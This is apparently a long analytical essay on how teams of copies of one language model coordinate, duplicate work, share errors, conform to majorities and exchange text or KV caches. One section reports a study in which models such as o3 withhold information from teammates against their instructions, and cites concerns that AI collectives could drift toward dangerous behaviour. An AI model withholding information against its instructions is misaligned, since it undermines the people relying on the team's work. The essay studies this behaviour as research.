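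They did measure quality when they compared their structure with other systems on five small applications, again using one model throughout. Their structure completed 84% of the required functions, while MetaGPT, an older framework that gives agents the roles of a software company, completed 51%. It also used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so it may have done better by writing more. It scored 85.7% in a comparison with the coding agent Claude Code, which scored 82.0% with about the same number of tokens. Most of that gap comes from two of the five applications, and chance could easily explain it.

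A more basic limitation is that no application in the comparison with Claude Code took more than 13,000 tokens in total. A current model can hold all of that in its context, so the specialists had little opportunity to form different pictures of the project. The study shows that a coordinator needn't do harm on small jobs, but not whether it preserves conceptual integrity on a large one.

### When every copy sees a different piece

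A copy on a large project knows some files well and has never opened the rest. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) reduces this situation to a puzzle. A team has to identify a hidden flag from 28 candidates, but each agent sees only a rectangle covering a sixteenth of the flag. The agents talk in random pairs. Each message names a country and gives a one-sentence reason, and an agent remembers the last eight messages. In the experiment on team size, every agent ran GPT-4o, so all of them shared weights.

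Average accuracy rose up to 16 agents and then declined. The way teams failed also changed.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

The ranges reflect different cut-offs for what counts as agreement or a camp. In the remaining runs, opinions were scattered. In one series with the French flag, a group of four agents had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has a white stripe in the middle and a red one on the right. Together, the 64 agents must have seen most of the flag, including the blue stripe that rules out Peru.

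Pavlova and Tanaka explain the camps with a simple model. Some rectangles clearly point to the true country, some clearly point to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear evidence never change their minds, while the others copy what they hear. If a fraction a of the rectangles clearly points to a given country, the probability that nobody in a team of N has clear evidence for it is (1 − a)^N. Suppose 29% of rectangles clearly point to the true country and 16% to the rival, which is close to one of the cases they calculate. In a team of four, there is a 25% chance that nobody has clear evidence for the true country and a 50% chance that nobody has it for the rival. In a team of 16, those chances fall to 0.4% and 6%. The larger team therefore almost certainly includes somebody who can correct a false agreement, but it usually also includes somebody who will never give up the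 rival.

Let f_T and f_R be the fractions of the team with firm evidence for the truth and the rival, and let x be the fraction of undecided agents who currently believe the truth. If undecided agents copy both sides equally readily, x rises at a rate proportional to f_T(1 − x) and falls at a rate proportional to f_R·x. It settles where the two rates are equal, at x = f_T/(f_T + f_R). In the example that is about 64%, so the team stays split roughly two to one however long it talks. This version of the model explains the camps but not the peak in accuracy, because its average accuracy never falls as the team grows. When the researchers added a bias towards the truth and averaged over the evidence measured in actual runs, they got a peak, but at 32 agents rather than 16.

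Something similar can happen in software. A codebase halfway through a change of style contains evidence for both the old convention and the new one. A larger team of copies is more likely to include some that have read only old files and some that have read only new ones, and each group has good grounds for its view. Copies on a real project can show each other the files, whereas the agents in the game could only describe what they saw. The study also used GPT-4o, which is an old model. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed systems. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary from NTT Research, the laboratory behind the study, Chris Shaw notes that the figure of 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

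In another version of the experiment, a manager who saw no part of the flag decided from the reports of eight observers. A GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time, compared with about 48% for GPT-4o. Having one agent decide prevents the group from splitting into camps, but the decision then depends on how well that agent interprets the reports. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much agents were told to trust their peers. When every agent could see all the reports, stronger encouragement to rely on them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, the strongest encouragement did worse than more moderate encouragement because it also spread errors. Agreement among copies can therefore come from conformity as well as from evidence.

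### Does the same model mean the same goal?

A worker's picture of a project includes what the project is for. Copies have the same trained dispositions, so we might expect them to want the same thing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, test this under conditions that strongly favour cooperation. Ten agents running the same model play for 20 rounds. Each holds some of 100 pieces of information and has two tasks that each require four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Sending a piece costs nothing, the sender keeps it, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, always shares and submits immediately completes 204 tasks.

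Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure and teams of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully, o3 rose to 95%, so it could evidently ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, the result was only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and some other models withhold information even though they gain nothing by it.

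For o3-mini, that conclusion is doubtful. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when software did the asking. The software asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have been unable to handle so many requests rather than unwilling to answer them. The conclusion is better supported for GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45% of requests in the ordinary game and did very well when it didn't have to share.

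One reason identical agents can fail to help each other is that the same goal can refer to different things in different copies. The game credits each completed task to the agent that submits it. If the weights produce even a slight tendency to care about "my score", all ten copies share that tendency, but each applies it to a different score. A role on a project could have the same effect. A copy responsible for speed and a copy responsible for security may both be conscientious and still favor conflicting designs.

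Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) considers the same question for future AIs with general, roughly human abilities. Ngo expects that a group of them would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI that could do as much intellectual work, because the members may have different goals. He adds that competition between members could instead push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. His argument applies most directly to AIs that each learned from their own rewards, even if they started out identical, but copies of a current model haven't diverged in that way. One comment on the essay lists degrees of sameness, from copies that are identical in every bit, to copies that share an earlier memory, to copies that share a network but no memories. Teams of copies today fall within that range, so any difference in their goals has to come from their contexts.

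Ngo's concern about training does apply to copies. If a model learned its skills working alone, its training may never have rewarded it for helping a colleague. Training a group towards a joint goal is also difficult, because it is hard to tell which member deserves the credit. Yan similarly attributes the failure of Devin's subordinate agents to pass discoveries on to one another by default to training that never required it. In Yadav and colleagues' game, a 10% bonus for sharing was enough to make the withholding models much more cooperative, and explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit helped the models that struggled with the mechanics. Copies do have an advantage over people, because if a developer manages to train the habit of sharing into the weights, every copy has it at once.

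## What does it cost that the copies are alike?

Shared habits let copies agree on small decisions, such as what to name a variable, without discussing them. But when two jobs need doing, two copies tend to start on the same one and leave the other undone. Shared habits also lead copies to make the same mistakes, so a copy is less likely to catch another copy's errors than a colleague with different training would be.

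### Copies that pick the same task

Suppose ten copies read the same list of ten tasks and each picks one without consulting the others. Even if each copy is equally likely to pick any task, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no copy picks a given task, so they cover only about 6.5 tasks on average. If each copy picks one particular task 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, they cover about 4.6 on average.

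Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N copies choose independently from the same distribution over K targets, the probability that they all pick different targets is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). This limit is 87.5% for two copies and eight targets, and about 0.04% for ten copies and ten targets. Changing the model or prompt cannot raise the limit as long as all the copies share the same model and prompt.

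Copies that make no random choices can't take on different roles, even if they communicate. Dana Angluin established this for networks of identical processors in 1980. The standard version of the problem is to elect a leader, which means that exactly one processor must end up as leader and the rest must know that they aren't. The University of Freiburg lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof for processors in a ring that run the same deterministic program in step. They all start in the same state, so in every round they send and receive the same messages and compute the same new state. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment. The result also holds when every processor has a link to every other.

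Processors with distinct numbers can easily choose a leader by agreeing that the one with the highest number leads. Identical processors can do it with random choices. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* describes a method in which, when *a* candidates remain, each volunteers with probability 1/*a*. A lone volunteer becomes leader. If several volunteer, only they go on to the next round, and if nobody does, all the remaining candidates try again. This takes two rounds on average for two processors and only about 2.44 for a very large ring, but the processors have to know how many of them there are.

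Yuan and colleagues tested both remedies on copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model. Two copies had to collect eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages, and a target counted only if exactly one copy picked it. The researchers prompted each copy to work out a division of labour and take the part that matched its role. With the model's randomness switched off, pairs with identical descriptions finished 0.7% of the games. Naming the copies A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and naming them leader and follower raised it to 100%.

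The names worked because the copies also had instructions for using them. With a plain prompt and no randomness, copies named "leader" and "follower" kept going for the same target, changed their choices in the same way after each collision, and never finished a game.

Randomness helped much less than it should in theory. At the highest randomness setting tested, pairs without names finished only 11.3% of games. Two programs that chose each remaining target with equal probability would finish about 98%, so the copies evidently kept favouring the same targets. A developer who wants copies to separate at random should probably give them numbers from a random-number generator rather than rely on the model's variation.

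Showing the copies different text also leads them to make different choices, even when they need to make the same one. When the two copies saw the targets in opposite orders, pairs with an ordinary reasoning prompt finished 94.7% of games, up from 40.7%. In another version of the game, where both copies had to pick the same target at once, the opposite orders cut success from 96.7% to zero.

Stronger models may need less help. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told copies that their opponent was the same model, then had them play single rounds of simple games. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as a game-theoretic baseline for players who can't communicate, and 1 is the best joint result. Several small open models scored above 0 when the copies had to make the same choice, but below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at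 least 0.86 in both cases. Copies with identical inputs could hardly score that well when they had to choose differently, so Luna presumably relied on one copy being Player 1 and the other Player 2.

Real projects often use simple software to keep copies from duplicating work. When parallel copies of Claude wrote a C compiler at Anthropic, each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two copies tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another (InfoQ, 2026). An orchestrator that assigns the tasks also works, and even 10,000 copies need only 14 bits each for a unique number. Duplication is therefore easy to prevent if the team has a list of separate tasks, although according to slides from UT Austin, sixteen agents on the compiler project still all ran into the same bug.

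### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Teams also use several copies to check the same work and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each checker is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%, because all three are right or exactly two are. With eleven checkers, the probability is 98.8%. If the checkers always give the same answer, the majority is right 80% of the time no matter how many there are.

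Copies of a model usually fall in between, and the table shows two such cases. In the first, all the checkers give the same answer to half of the questions and err independently on the rest. In the second, a checker is right 95% of the time on 70% of the questions and 45% of the time on the other 30%, which tend to mislead the model. A single checker is right 80% of the time in every column.

| Checkers | Independent errors | Same answer to half the questions | Some misleading questions | Always the same answer |
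| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | 75% | 80% |

The team that shares half its answers can't get past 90%. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how little the extra checkers contribute. If each of N checkers is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the share of correct votes has variance

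p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

N correlated checkers therefore give a result about as stable as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ is 0.5, so eleven checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two.

The case with misleading questions is probably closer to how copies behave. As more copies vote, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. In this case, that answer is wrong for 30% of the questions, so accuracy eventually falls towards 70%, which is lower than the accuracy of one copy.

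### Copies that follow the majority

These calculations assume that the checkers vote before they see one another's answers. If they see them first, they may join the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026) measured this tendency in groups of up to 1,000 copies. Half of each group starts with one meaningless label and half with another. One copy at a time sees a list of everyone else's labels and chooses its own again. The copies have no memory, no reason to prefer either label, and no instruction to agree.

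Let m be the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first label is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the others. Suppose 60% of the group has the first label, so m = 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then chooses that label 69% of the time, and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, it does so only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is roughly βm for small m. Getting everyone to agree within a reasonable time takes more, about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

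For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each model has a size beyond which its copies effectively stop reaching agreement. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives these estimates:

| Model | Largest group that can agree |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

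GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in groups of 50. The newest of the ten models in the study dates from June 2024. More capable models generally had higher limits, so current models may well have limits above 1,000.

The limit may also depend on how the agents get their information. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents recognised a strong majority in a list of any length but missed weak majorities in long lists. If those misses cause the limit, giving each agent a tally should raise it. But De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline in simple counting on longer lists, so the explanation isn't settled.

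This kind of agreement is useful when a project needs a convention and any convention will do, but it does harm when one option is better. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the codebase. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes follow-up experiments in which models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers when told that a group had done so. In simulated groups of 50, a few agents programmed never to change their minds could win the rest over to their opinion, and the rest kept it even after the researchers removed those few.

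Tests on a single copy may not predict how a group of copies will behave. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can overturn agents' individual preferences. In an example from City St George's, Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay" when asked individually, but groups of six or more came to prefer "gay".

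People conform too, but some are more stubborn than others, whereas copies with the same context all have the same β. Some copies can still hold out if they have different evidence, as in the flag game, where partial views split teams into camps.

### Do different prompts, roles or evidence help?

A developer doesn't have to give every copy the same context. The experiments support this reply well for duplication, where a name and a rule for using it were enough, but they support it much less for shared errors.

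*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, a paper by Yang, Qu and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026), compared teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Some teams used copies of one model, and others mixed three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The agents had either the same prompt or different personas, such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician". They either voted once or debated for four rounds.

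| Team | Best accuracy, voting | Best accuracy, debating | Voting agents needed to match 16 copies with one prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies, same prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| Copies, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Mixed models, same prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
| Mixed models, different personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with two bounds. The first is that no team can learn more about the answer than the question leaves uncertain. The second depends on the number of "effective channels", meaning lines of reasoning that don't repeat one another. Under idealised assumptions, if each channel has a chance α of supplying any missing piece of evidence, at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty remains on average after K channels. With α = 0.5, at most half remains after one channel and about 6% after four. Sixteen copies that all reason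 alike count as one channel.

The result that two diverse agents can match sixteen copies compares mixed teams with an average over the three models, not with copies of the best one. A mixed team may win partly because it includes a model that is better than the average, so the comparison doesn't show that two mixed agents beat sixteen copies of the best model. All three models are also small and old, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger ones.

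The finding most relevant to teams of copies is that personas alone added only about half a percentage point to accuracy. Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of effective channels from how similar the agents' written reasoning was. On ARC, a set of science questions, giving voting copies different personas raised this estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the estimate less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The personas evidently affected how the reasoning was written more than whether it was correct.

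Using different models doesn't make errors independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than a panel of different models. By the variance formula above, nine judges worth two independent votes would have a correlation of about 0.44.

Giving copies different evidence is more promising than giving them different personas, because evidence can correct a mistake that every copy would otherwise make. If a copy runs the program and sees it crash, it has a reason to reject code that looked correct to all of them. Yang and colleagues varied only models and personas, so they didn't test this, but Yan's experience with fresh-context reviewers also suggests that different evidence helps. The source of the evidence matters too, because a copy that writes the program's tests may misread the requirement in the same way as the copy that wrote the code.

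## How much must copies still tell each other?

A copy that has seen different evidence can correct the others only after telling them about it. When people share evidence, they spend part of their effort conveying the facts and part making themselves understood, for example by defining terms or explaining why something matters. Shared weights can remove most of the explaining, but they don't give a copy the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

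### What shared weights save

Coding theory measures each part in bits. Suppose a copy tests a module and reports one of four outcomes: it passes (half of the time), times out (a quarter), crashes (an eighth) or returns a wrong value (an eighth). The code with the shortest average length uses one bit for a pass, two for a time-out and three for each of the others, which averages 1.75 bits per report. This minimum is called the entropy of the outcomes, H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

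Now suppose the code rests on mistaken expectations q, in which half of the tests return wrong values, a quarter crash, and time-outs and passes make up an eighth each. Passes then get a three-bit label although they are the most common outcome, and the average report takes 2.625 bits. In general, describing data from p with a code designed for q takes on average

H(p) + D(p‖q) bits,

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) is the penalty for wrong expectations, here 0.875 bits.

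A database specialist needs extra words when writing to a designer, who doesn't expect what another database specialist would take for granted. Copies assign the same probabilities to the same text, so a sender can leave out whatever it would assume in the receiver's place and can need almost no extra words. Copies need more of them on an unusual project, where they all share the same wrong expectations.

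The saving also depends on how much context the copies share. A copy can follow the message "Use the same default as the sorting filter" only if it has read the sorting filter or can look it up. To write the shortest message that works in ordinary prose, the sender has to know what the receiver has read. Knowing this is easy just after a fork and gets harder with every file that either copy opens. In theory, a sender who knows only how the two contexts are statistically related can do as well on long blocks of data, but that takes special codes.

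However alike two copies are, the entropy of what one has learned and the other hasn't remains. If one copy has found out which of 1,024 equally likely settings causes a fault, telling another takes ten bits, less than the maximum of 17 bits that one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry. The two copies working on Jinja2 never settled whether a default value should be True or False. Sending that value would have taken only about one bit, but they had trouble choosing what to send.

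*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which accurate messages contain nothing useful. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types. In a larger test with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications was right in all 60. Both of the Qwen models in the test had estimated their probabilities exactly, so the whole loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

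### Checking for agreement and finding a conflict

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds part of the data. The parties, traditionally called Alice and Bob, agree on a procedure in advance and can compute as much as they like. They already understand each other perfectly, so any minimum that applies to them also applies to two copies of one model.

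Alice and Bob can check whether their two long texts are identical by sending very few bits. They use shared random numbers to pick about half of the bit positions, and each counts the ones there. Alice sends one bit to show whether her count is odd or even, and Bob compares it with his own. The results always match if the texts are the same, and differ with probability one half if the texts differ anywhere. After 20 rounds, a difference goes undetected about once in a million times, whether the texts have a thousand bits or a billion. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) credits Andrew Yao with this constant bound. Without randomness, according to the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the same check takes n bits for texts of n bits, which is as many as sending the whole text.

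Two forks could check whether they still have the same project notes by comparing short checksums of them. Their orchestrator can supply the shared random numbers for this check, and ordinary software can do the calculation. If the notes differ, checking them half by half locates a difference among a million tokens in about 20 steps. But the check compares characters, so it will also report a difference when two copies have worded the same plan differently.

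Copies must communicate more to find a conflict between their planned changes than to check whether their texts match. A random check of the whole text can reveal a difference anywhere in it, but an overlap can be one item among thousands of harmless ones. Suppose each copy has a list of the items it intends to change, out of n possible items. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) gives the known result that finding out whether the lists overlap takes on the order of n bits of communication, even if the copies use randomness and accept a wrong answer a third of the time.

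| Question | Bits needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Are two texts of n bits identical, without randomness? | n |
| Are they identical, with shared randomness? | a constant number |
| Do two sets drawn from n possible items overlap? | on the order of n |
| Do they overlap, if each has at most k items? | on the order of k |
| What is one entry in a table of K yes-or-no entries, if the sender doesn't know which entry is wanted? | on the order of K |
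| What is that entry, if the receiver asks first? | about log₂ K + 1 |

These are worst-case bounds, so some inputs require this much communication, but a typical project may not. Small sets require less, by a result that *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) attributes to Håstad and Wigderson. In a repository of 3,337 files, marking every file as touched or untouched takes 3,337 bits, but two copies that each edit ten files can check for overlap with far fewer. Conflicting assumptions are harder to find than overlapping edits because the items to compare are all the decisions a copy might have made, and nobody has a list of them.

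Asking first, the last case in the table, saves a lot of communication if the receiver knows what to ask. Chu and Shen tested this with one agent that knew an error code and another that had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no decisions. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, teams of either Qwen model answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the error code spoke first. They got 74 right when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the error code. Encoding the manual compactly removed the difference, because the whole manual then fit within the limit.

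Dense messages are harder to read, however. With 1,024 decisions, the whole table fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when given eight times the allowance for reasoning. Asking first also fails if the model doesn't ask. A small Gemma model left the error code out of 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than with the one-way method.

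Many useful tasks need much less communication than the worst case. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study w agents that each hold an equal part of a long input. Looking up a single value takes a constant amount of communication, because only the agent that has the value needs to reply. Tracking a state through a long list of changes, such as whether a switch is on after many flips, takes a number of messages proportional to w, because each agent can reduce its part to one short result. A question like "who is the friend of b's boss?" takes about as many messages as it has steps, because each answer determines what to ask next.

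Communication does not grow with the length of the input in any of these cases. The proofs assume an idealised model that follows the best procedure without errors, but they show that a large project doesn't always require much communication. How much the copies must communicate depends on whether each part of the work can be reduced to a short result that the others can use.

### How much can one copy read?

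When nobody knows which facts the others will need, the simplest policy is to tell everyone everything. The main obstacle is the size of the context window. Suppose 201 copies each post a 5,000-token report. Every copy then has to read the other 200 reports, or 1 million tokens, which leaves only 50,000 tokens of GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000-token window for its own work. Models also already use long contexts less well than short ones. Time and money are smaller obstacles. At the speeds used earlier, writing a report takes 100 seconds and reading the others takes about 67. The reading costs about $2,000 at full price, or a little over $200 if the copies share stored text.

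If a context window holds L tokens and each report takes m, a team whose members all read each other's reports can have at most 1 + L/m members. With a million-token window, ten thousand copies would have to keep their reports to about 100 tokens each, and a second round wouldn't fit unless they discarded or compacted the first. Because the copies share weights, they can shorten their reports by leaving out explanations. If that halves m, the limit on team size roughly doubles, but the team's total reading still grows with the square of its size.

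Murat Demirbas, a computer scientist who works on distributed systems, argued on his blog in January 2026 that coordination among agents still grows quadratically with their number. *The Mythical Agent-Month* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes Jason Gorman, who takes the same view of the lines of communication in a team: "Coordinating humans or agents, it's still coordination."

In the earlier example, the best team had about fifteen people. If copies cut the time each conversation takes a hundredfold but the quadratic growth remained, the formula for T(n) gives a best team of about 155 members, which would finish roughly ten times sooner. That team would still spend about half its time talking, as the fifteen people did, and adding more copies would slow it down. Demirbas's point therefore holds even if each conversation takes far less time.

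Copies don't all have to communicate with one another. They can work in a reporting tree where each manager reads reports from ten copies, so 1,000 workers need 100 managers, ten senior managers and one copy at the top. If each report is 5,000 tokens long, no copy reads more than 50,000 tokens. Together, the copies read about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 5 billion if the 1,000 workers all read one another's reports. The tree has 1,110 links, while the same copies could form more than 600,000 pairs. News from the workers reaches the top in a little over five minutes, nearly all of it spent writing the reports.

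So quadratic growth isn't inevitable for teams of copies or teams of people. It returns when every part of a project can affect every other part, because all those dependencies then have to pass through the tree's managers. The best arrangement varies with the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a central coordinator raised performance by 80.9% on tasks that divide into parallel parts, such as financial analysis. On web navigation, it raised performance by only 0.2%, while direct communication between agents raised it by 9.2%.

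### What do summaries lose?

The copy at the top of the tree reads 50,000 tokens in place of the 5 million its workers wrote, or one for every hundred. The value of the tree depends on what those 50,000 tokens include.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) offers a way to define the loss. Let M be everything the sender knows, m the message it sends, X what the next worker already has, and Y the result that worker should produce. The loss is

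I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X),

where I(M; Y | X) is the information that M provides about Y beyond what X already provides. The loss is never negative, because a summary can't contain more about the result than its source. It is zero if the summary keeps everything the next worker needs, however much else it drops. A 100-to-1 summary can therefore be perfect, but only for a particular reader with a particular task.

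The same principle also applies to the choice to split the work at all. *PACE* (2026) discusses an argument by Tran and Kiela that, with a fixed number of reasoning tokens, passing reasoning between agents can't provide more information about the solution than letting one agent do all the thinking. This holds only if the single agent can use a long context without performing worse. No current copy can hold 5 million tokens, so that much material has to be split among copies despite the tree's losses.

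A short message loses little as it passes from agent to agent if the model is good. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent briefs with twelve facts through chains of six agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's version and had to write out the full brief again. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested, and all of them survived when the agents wrote plain prose and were told to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format.

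These agents had to keep everything, but a manager in the tree has to discard nine tenths of what it reads. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that results like this happen when each stage transforms the content instead of repeating it. A reporting tree transforms content at every level.

Summaries are most likely to hide conflicts between workers, because one copy has to see both choices to notice the conflict. Suppose two workers have made incompatible choices, and each choice has a 10% chance of being kept each time a manager summarises it. If the workers report to the same manager, that manager sees both choices. If they share only a senior manager, that copy has a 1% chance of seeing both. If they share only the top copy, the chance is one in 10,000. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen pairs have the same manager, and about 90%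 share only the top copy. Across all pairs, some copy sees both choices about 1% of the time.

If managers recognise an important detail and keep it 90% of the time, that figure rises to 67%. The tree is therefore fairly good at passing up clearly important details and very bad at passing up ones like the Jinja2 default, which look routine until someone compares them. The obvious remedy is to put closely connected work under the same manager, but that requires knowing the connections in advance. Managers can also keep the original reports and consult them when a question comes up. This takes much less reading than sending everything upwards, but somebody has to suspect a conflict before they look.

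Agents also pass on false statements. In another experiment, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along a chain of copies of the small model. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief contradicted it, so the agents could not correct it. A manager that reads several reports on related work has a better chance of correcting an error. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, errors grew 17.2-fold among agents that worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator.

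### Passing internal states instead of text

Copies of one model can communicate in a way that people can't, by passing each other the stored results of their computation. As a language model processes text, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer and stores them in a KV cache. It then uses the cache to generate the next token without processing the earlier text again. Copies have the same weights, so one can use another's cache directly. Two different models normally need a trained translator to do this.

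*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a method for building teams that communicate this way. Each agent reasons by feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input, usually for a few dozen steps. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text. Compared with teams that exchanged text, these teams were about four times faster and used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens. Their accuracy was on average 2.8% higher in one of the two team structures tested and 4.6% higher in the other.

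The speed gain is convincing, but the accuracy gain is small and uneven. On several benchmarks the text team did as well or slightly better. The competition mathematics tests have 30 problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points is one problem. Zou and colleagues calculate that, in theory, their internal steps can be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text, depending on the model's size. That describes how much a vector could express, not how much useful information it held in these tests. The agents also all received the same question, so they had few private facts to pass on.

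*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connected different models by training a small network to merge one model's cache into another's while both read the same question. Compared with exchanging text messages, this raised average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points and was 2.5 times faster on average. The paper also tested the method with two copies of one small model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 41.5% with further training but no connection, 46.4% when connected to a copy of itself, and 48.0% when connected to a different model. The copy provided about three quarters of the gain that the different model did, although it had read only what the receiver had. That gain must have come from the trained connection and extra processing of the same text, not from new facts.

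*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses of a cache. One copy of Qwen3-4B sent its cache to another, with parts blanked out. When the receiver could also read the original question, it scored 88.3% on a set of school mathematics problems with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, compared with 91.7% with the full cache. When it couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. This fits the coding argument that a receiver needs very little from the sender if it already has the text, but most of the cache if it doesn't.

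In these systems, one copy finishes its reasoning before another uses it. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) instead lets copies share one cache while they work, so each sees the others' tokens as they appear. The copies decide how to divide a problem. After every thousand tokens, the software prompts a random copy to check whether its work is redundant, and the copy often detects when it is. Two copies wrote nearly twice as many tokens per second as one, and four wrote 3.2 to 3.6 times as many. On a set of 817 mathematics problems, teams reached a given accuracy in fewer consecutive steps than a single copy did.

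This almost removes the delay and effort of sending messages, but it worked less reliably with small models and long contexts, and the speed tests stopped at about 16,000 tokens. The shared cache also has to fit into the context each copy can attend to. If 201 copies shared a million-token cache, each could write just under 5,000 tokens before the cache was full, which is almost exactly the limit for posting text to everyone.

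Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, call the problem "context re-expansion". They divided about 120,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles among three copies, which had to help a fourth answer a question. When the three sent their full caches, the fourth had too little room left to write an answer in any of the tasks with Qwen 3 8B. Splitting the reading gained nothing, because the fourth copy still had to hold all of it. The full caches for 120,000 tokens also take up about 16 gibibytes, at 144 kibibytes per token for this model, while the text itself needs roughly half a megabyte.

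An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the amount of information a context window can hold depends on more than its length. A model answered 58.4% of questions correctly on its own and 63.4% when it first read some worked examples. When the researchers deleted the examples from the cache and kept only the entries for the question, the model still scored 62.3%. Those entries had kept most of the benefit of the examples, which no longer took up any room. But worked examples mainly show a model how to answer, and it is much less clear that a cache could absorb thousands of separate facts in the same way. In any case, the number of positions a copy can attend to stays the same.

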